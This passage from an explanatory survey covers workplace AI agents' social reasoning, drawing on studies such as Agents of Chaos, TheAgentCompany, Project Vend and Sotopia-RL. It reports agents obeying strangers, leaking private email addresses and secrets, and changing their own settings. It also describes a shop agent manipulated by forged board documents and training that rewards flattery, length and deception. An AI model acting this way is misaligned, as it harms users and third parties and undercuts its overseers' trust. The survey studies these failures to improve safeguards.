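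In a comparison that came close to a controlled test, the same researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, although both ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same owner. The difference must have come from their earlier conversations or from chance. After the two agents discussed the requests, Doug warned Mira about the researcher, and Mira said it would refuse such requests in future. The team found no lasting record of this decision in Mira's files. A colleague who heard the promise would probably rely on it, but Mira might have forgotten it by the next conversation.

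The agents also lost track of who could read what. Ash said it would reply only by email, then posted in a public channel and revealed that there was a secret. Doug refused a stranger's request to arrange a meeting with its owner, but disclosed the owner's private email address. Models showed a similar weakness in multiple-choice tests of working out who knows what, but in these cases the agent was also the source of the information.

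A competent employee knows when to hand a matter over to someone else. *Agents of Chaos* uses Reuth Mirsky's six-level scale of autonomy to describe how its agents lacked this ability. At level 2, an agent can carry out well-defined parts of a task. At level 3, it can also recognise that a situation is beyond its competence and pass control to a person. The researchers judge that their agents had the understanding of level 2 but took actions suited to level 4, such as changing their own settings. The same agents often asked their owners for detailed instructions on routine work, but did not reliably ask for help when it mattered.

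### Simulated colleagues

A simulation lets researchers test every agent in the same workplace. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), by Frank Xu, Yufan Song and colleagues, simulates a software firm with its own chat system, file store and project records. Language models play the agent's colleagues, each with a name, a job and some information to share. The benchmark has 175 tasks, from programming to personnel and finance, and many require the agent to ask a colleague for something.

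When the benchmark came out, the best agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fully completed 24% of the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 30% in the researchers' 2025 update. These scores are out of date, because both models are much weaker than today's. The scores also depend on programming and website use as well as social skill, so a low score doesn't mean that an agent misread its colleagues.

In one task, a colleague suggested that the agent next introduce itself to a particular member of the frontend team. Most people would have done so, but the agent treated the task as finished. In another, the agent couldn't find the right person in the chat system, so it gave a different user that person's name. It had treated "ask this person" as a requirement to meet and overlooked why that person's answer mattered.

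The simulated colleagues were also easier to deal with than real ones, because they generally had no stake in the outcome and no reason to hide what they knew. An agent could therefore do well in this firm without having to work out why somebody was being unhelpful.

### A shop with real customers

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers through the office chat. Customers persuaded it to give many discounts and some free goods, and the shop lost money.

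Claudius once recognised a mistake but went on to repeat it. An employee asked why it offered a discount to Anthropic staff when they made up nearly all its customers. Claudius agreed that this was a good point and announced a plan to end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suspected that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

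In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop moved to newer versions of Claude, gained better tools and opened in more offices. Another agent, called Seymour Cash, became its chief executive. The shop did considerably better financially. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to fixed procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which make an agent less dependent on its judgment of whom to please.

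Claudius still had trouble telling who had authority, and adding a chief executive gave customers one more person to impersonate or overrule. While staff were choosing a name for the new chief executive, Claudius came to believe that they had elected a colleague called Mihir to run the business. In a separate trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters used invented board documents to convince the shop's agents that the board had suspended the chief executive's powers, and nearly everything became free.

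Project Vend had real money and customers, which the simulation lacked, but it was a demonstration rather than an experiment. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the management at about the same time, so the results don't show how much each change helped. Many customers were testing the shop for fun. Ordinary office workers might put less pressure on an agent, though they would have more to gain from one that approves expenses than from one that sells snacks.

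### Influence without a title

None of these studies tests the knowledge that Krackhardt measured. In *Agents of Chaos*, the important roles were official ones, such as owner and stranger. The simulated colleagues had fixed jobs, and the shop had an official chain of command. Other tests measure whether a model can tell who is whose boss, or who has more power in a film scene. No published test seems to measure whether an agent can find the person whom everyone consults, detect that two departments vote together, or suspect that a colleague is delaying a project to protect their own.

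Krackhardt's method would be a reasonable starting point. Researchers could give an agent several months of a firm's email, with employees' consent, ask it who goes to whom for advice, and compare its answers with the links that both people confirm. They could give the same messages to human newcomers to see how much anyone can infer from them. In a second test, they could give the agent a task that succeeds only if it approaches the right person first, because an agent might identify the links correctly and then fail to use them.

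Testing whether an agent can identify people's hidden interests would be harder, since there may be no agreed answer to compare with. People don't always admit why they oppose something, and sometimes they aren't sure themselves. A simulation can assign each character a secret motive, but it will probably be simpler than real colleagues' motives. Email also leaves out much of what people say in person, and the most influential person in a small firm may write very little.

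### Whom developers tell their models to obey

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a ranking of who may instruct their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, uses the term "principals" for the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to. These are Anthropic, operators (the companies that build products with Claude and usually write the system prompt) and users. Claude is generally meant to trust them in that order, but the order isn't absolute. For example, an operator may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against users' basic interests.

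OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a chain of command. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by developers' instructions, users' instructions and finally guidelines, which act as defaults. If two instructions conflict, the model should normally follow the higher-ranked one.

Under both documents, emails, web pages and tool results have no authority of their own, so a model should treat an instruction inside them as information. In the salary case, the analyst is the assistant's user and the director's message is an email in the inbox, so the assistant should treat the message as information about what the director wants rather than as an order.

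The case becomes harder if the firm's system prompt says that the assistant serves all employees, because the director is then a user with the same formal standing as the analyst and the finance lead. Anthropic's constitution says that one user may have authority over some matters and another user over others, as in a human organisation. This is the right principle, but the assistant still needs to know how this firm divides authority, and a system prompt of a few paragraphs will rarely cover who may see a draft.

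The constitution also says that if an agent without the authority to approve an action reports that someone else has approved it, Claude should treat this as a report and not as the approval itself. Claude should check consequential approvals against other information and be wary of appeals to special authority or urgency. By the same reasoning, if the director writes "the finance lead said it's fine", the assistant should check with the finance lead before sending the draft.

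People who can't give the assistant instructions are the hardest to rank. Both companies want their models to avoid harming third parties, but a chain of command mainly determines whose instructions prevail. It can't determine how much the assistant may inconvenience the analyst to protect the colleagues listed in the draft. That depends on how sensitive the figures are, who would see them and what people in this firm expect.

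Publishing a ranking also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. The small Llama model that Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested mostly failed to follow the system prompt when the user contradicted it. Doug and Mira ran on Claude, whose constitution Anthropic had published the month before, and they still ran commands for strangers. Their owner could have explicitly forbidden this, but an owner can't list everyone who might write and everything they might want, so the model needs some judgment of its own.

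A model can follow its ranking perfectly and still lack the fact it needs to decide what to do. If the finance lead is on leave and her deputy tells the assistant to go ahead, neither document can establish whether the deputy may release the draft. Someone in the firm probably knows, and the assistant has to work out who.

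## What would close the gap?

If the assistant doesn't know whether the deputy may release the salary draft, a more capable model won't necessarily help, because the answer depends on the firm's rules. Other failures have other causes. Developers can often find the cause by adding help one piece at a time:

| What the developer adds | What success would suggest | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The missing fact, such as who may release the draft | The agent lacked information | Records of people and permissions |
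| A reminder to consider what each person knows, with no new facts | The agent had the knowledge but didn't use it | Prompts |
| Both, and the agent still fails | No success, so the agent probably lacks the ability | Training |

### Telling the agent who people are

A new employee could mishandle the salary draft too. On her first day, she can't tell whether an email signed by a regional director really came from the director, who owns the file or whether directors usually see drafts. Firms deal with this by giving employees logins, job titles and access rights, and by putting them among colleagues who remember what happened last time. An agent needs equivalents of these.

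The firm's login system can verify identity by attaching an account to each message, and the agent's software can give the model this account separately from the text. *Agents of Chaos* warns against confusing a displayed identity with verified authority. Anyone can write "this is the finance lead" in an email, and many chat services let people choose the name that others see.

A chart of roles and permissions has to be more detailed than an organisation chart. For the salary draft, it might state that the analyst may read the file but not pass it on, and that the deputy may release it only while the finance lead is on leave. An entry like that would settle the deputy's case, but somebody has to write it and keep it up to date.

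Memory of past dealings can fill some of the gaps. If the finance lead sent the director the last three drafts herself, the request is probably routine. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* had a memory made up of a long-term file and daily logs, but they could edit these files and even their own operating instructions. A stranger who talked an agent into changing them could affect how it treated people in later conversations. The record of owners and permissions should therefore be kept where the agent can read it but not change it.

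How a memory stores what people say also matters. The memory module in *ZenGen* records who holds each belief, on what evidence and when, and keeps contradictory entries instead of overwriting them. In the salary case, it could store "the director says the finance lead agreed" rather than "the finance lead agreed". On a test of beliefs about beliefs, the module raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy from 75.1% to 80.3%. The gain came from questions about beliefs nested three or four deep, while accuracy on simpler questions rose little or fell slightly. When the model recorded a belief wrongly, the mistake could carry over into its answer.

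Good records still don't guarantee that the model will follow them, because it reads them in the same stream of text as the director's message. An ordinary program outside the model should therefore make the final check on permission. When the model tries to send the file, the program looks up the recipient's account, the file and the action, and blocks the email unless an entry allows it, however impatient the director is.

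This check can block a file more easily than it can block information in a message. An assistant that has read the draft could still mention someone's new salary in an email. To prevent that, the firm would have to withhold the draft whenever the assistant deals with the director, but then the assistant couldn't answer the director's legitimate questions about it. Having records also doesn't make an agent notice when it lacks information. A sensible new employee would ask someone, but the deployed agents often failed to do so.

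### Prompts that ask for another perspective

When a model has the knowledge but doesn't use it, a prompt may be enough. Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, introduced a method called SimToM, based on simulation theory. It has two steps:

1. The model reduces the story to what the character knows.
2. The model answers the question using only this shorter version.

In the story about Sally, the first step removes the sentence in which Anne moves the marble. The shorter story mentions only the basket, so nothing in it suggests the answer "the box". Wilf and colleagues report a substantial improvement over existing methods without extra training. But a model that can't identify what Sally saw will remove the wrong sentences in the first step.

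It is unclear how much such prompts help models trained to reason, which can list what each character knows without being asked. Strong models may still benefit, since a reminder to consider what its partner knew helped Gemini 3.1 Pro in the hardest condition of Rocca and colleagues' word game.

*ZenGen* tested a more elaborate kind of help. Its system chooses a procedure from a library of 76, such as one for working out whether a speaker knew that a remark would hurt. It can also add memories and background knowledge about social norms. Across five models and three benchmarks, the full system improved 14 of the 15 results, and the average gain over all 15 was 3.7 points. However, the team switched off the models' thinking mode, so the experiment doesn't show whether the system would add anything to a model's own reasoning.

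GPT-5.5 did better with the memory modules alone than with the full system on all three benchmarks. The system chose the right family of procedures 94% of the time but an acceptable procedure only 74% of the time. An unsuitable procedure can spoil an answer that the model would otherwise have got right.

An office assistant also has to recognise when to take someone's perspective. Its developer could instruct it to consider, before sending any email, what the recipient knows and who might object. This is easy to implement, but general reminders have had mixed results in the tests of norms and privacy.

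### Training on simulated conversations

Developers can try to use reinforcement learning to teach a model an ability it lacks. The model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to do what scored well. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) used this method to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in Sotopia's simulated conversations.

1. **Scenario.** Each character has a private goal. In one Sotopia example, Sophia needs to sell her apples at $2.00 a pound, and Mia wants to pay $1.50.
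2. **Partner.** A language model plays the other character. Yu and colleagues first had GPT-4o play both sides, and trained the small model to imitate these conversations.
3. **Reward.** After a conversation ends, GPT-4o scores how far Sophia reached her goal and how much each of her remarks contributed, from 0 to 1. Multiplying the two gives each remark a goal score. GPT-4o does the same for the relationship between the characters and for what Sophia learned. The three scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and averaged, so a remark with 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 earns 0.6.
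4. **Update.** A second model learns to predict these rewards from the conversation so far. The first model then writes several possible replies, and training makes those with above-average predicted rewards more likely. If four replies score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the last two become more likely and the others less.

Letting GPT-4o see how the conversation ended made a large difference. The fully trained model averaged 7.81 out of 10 for reaching its goals in the hardest scenarios. When GPT-4o scored each remark without seeing what came next, the average was 6.69, no better than the 6.76 from imitation alone.

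People who rated the conversations saw a smaller improvement than GPT-4o did:

| How the model was trained | GPT-4o's rating | People's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π, an earlier method | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Reward for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Reward for goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Compared with the earlier method, training with the full reward raised GPT-4o's ratings by 0.97 points and human ratings by 0.48. Most of the difference between those gains comes from adding relationship and knowledge to the reward, which raised GPT-4o's ratings by 0.60 points but human ratings by only 0.09. GPT-4o also supplied the rewards for training, so the model probably learned partly to match GPT-4o's preferences.

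Yu and colleagues argue that the model didn't merely exploit its judge or its partner, because the improvement held across five judges and five partners. But all five judges were language models and may share preferences. The improvement over imitation also ranged from 1.48 points when the partner was GPT-4o, whose conversations the model had imitated, to 0.17 when the partner was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

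The trained model was also worse at keeping secrets. On a scale from −10 to 0, it averaged −0.61 across all 90 scenarios, compared with −0.09 after imitation alone. When the reward gave the goal double weight, the score fell to −1.31. Secrets weren't part of the reward, so there was no direct penalty for giving one away to close a deal. The same behaviour would be a problem in an assistant with access to salary figures.

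Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, had a single model play every character and learn from all of them, with GPT-5 scoring the finished conversations. The trained model also did better on skills that weren't scored during training, especially seeking compromise, which may mean that the training carried over to them. But GPT-5 judged these skills too, and it may give higher marks on every scale to a conversation it rates highly overall.

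*ZenGen* trained models on written questions instead of conversations. The team found a model's weaknesses, had stronger models write new questions targeting them, and sent questions for repair if the model could answer them without the story. The model first learned from worked answers and then through reinforcement learning. Average scores on five benchmarks rose by 4.3 to 7.8 points. The best of the trained models, with 27 billion parameters, reached 79.8%, slightly ahead of GPT-5.5.

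The gains were 10 to 16 points on a test of emotional understanding but only 0.5 to 4.9 on SoMBench. Some of the material used to diagnose weaknesses followed the formats of existing benchmarks, though not their questions, so higher scores on those benchmarks are weak evidence that the skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Models also improved little on negotiation, trust, group dynamics and power, the skills an office assistant needs most. The team suggests that improving these skills may require richer data from interactions.

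### What a model judge rewards

A model judge can be reasonably accurate and still be a risky source of training rewards. In 20 conversations, GPT-4o's scores for individual remarks correlated with those of four people at .64 to .77, while the people's scores correlated with each other at .72 to .93. But training a model to score highly will also teach it to give replies that the judge overrates, which developers call reward hacking.

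A judge that reads only the transcript could reward flattery. *Social Intelligence and Human-AI Collaboration*, an online survey of research on agents, describes sycophancy as a failure to take someone's perspective, because the model mistakes what people say they want for what they need. The judge could make the same mistake and reward an apology when the assistant should have explained that the forecast was right. Judges may also favour long replies. Yu and colleagues' model wrote 77 words per remark, about twice as many as after imitation alone. They interpret this as richer conversation, but the judge's preference for length could also explain it.

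Simulated conversations also end before they have consequences. One of the skills Jiang and colleagues measured is using promises to win cooperation. In their example, a character who wants fried chicken tonight promises to go to a salad bar tomorrow. The simulation never reaches the next day, so the model can score well without ever keeping a promise, whereas a real colleague would remember a broken one.

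Scoring results instead of impressions avoids some of these problems. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model on Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to vote out hidden werewolves. The reward depended mainly on which side won, and the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. But a poor remark can still earn a reward if its side wins. Training failed easily without safeguards, such as having GPT-5 withhold rewards from remarks that repeated the instructions or mixed languages. Werewolves also win by hiding who they are and turning the others against innocent players, and few firms would want their assistant to practise this.

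Rewards could instead come from mistakes that agents have made. *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot benchmark, turns recorded failures by groups of agents into test questions and rewards. It uses only failures in which the other agent's state can be identified, so it can't cover them all. A reward could also account for whether an agent keeps secrets and for the interests of people outside the conversation, which the three-part reward in *Sotopia-RL* left out.

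### Cost and evidence

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence outside simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Records and outside checks | Staff time to keep them current, and some delayed requests | Some, from the fixed procedures in Anthropic's shop, but several things changed at once |
| Prompts | Extra text for the model to process | None in the tests of SimToM and *ZenGen* |
| Training | Computing, scored conversations or questions, and a model that the developer can change | People rated finished simulated conversations |

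Records and permission checks are the best place to start, since they deal with failures that social skill can't prevent. A developer can easily try prompts on each new model and drop them if they don't help.

Training costs more, though not always much more. Jiang and colleagues used eight high-end graphics processors and about 3,200 conversations to train a small model. A firm that rents a leading model usually can't retrain it as freely and has to rely on the company that built it. But training is the remedy most likely to add an ability the model lacks.

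Yu and colleagues leave for future work any conversations between their trained model and people, and Jiang and colleagues tested theirs only against other models. A useful next trial would give some office workers a trained assistant and others the untrained version, without telling them which they had. The researchers should then ask the workers' colleagues, as well as the workers, whether the assistant behaved well.
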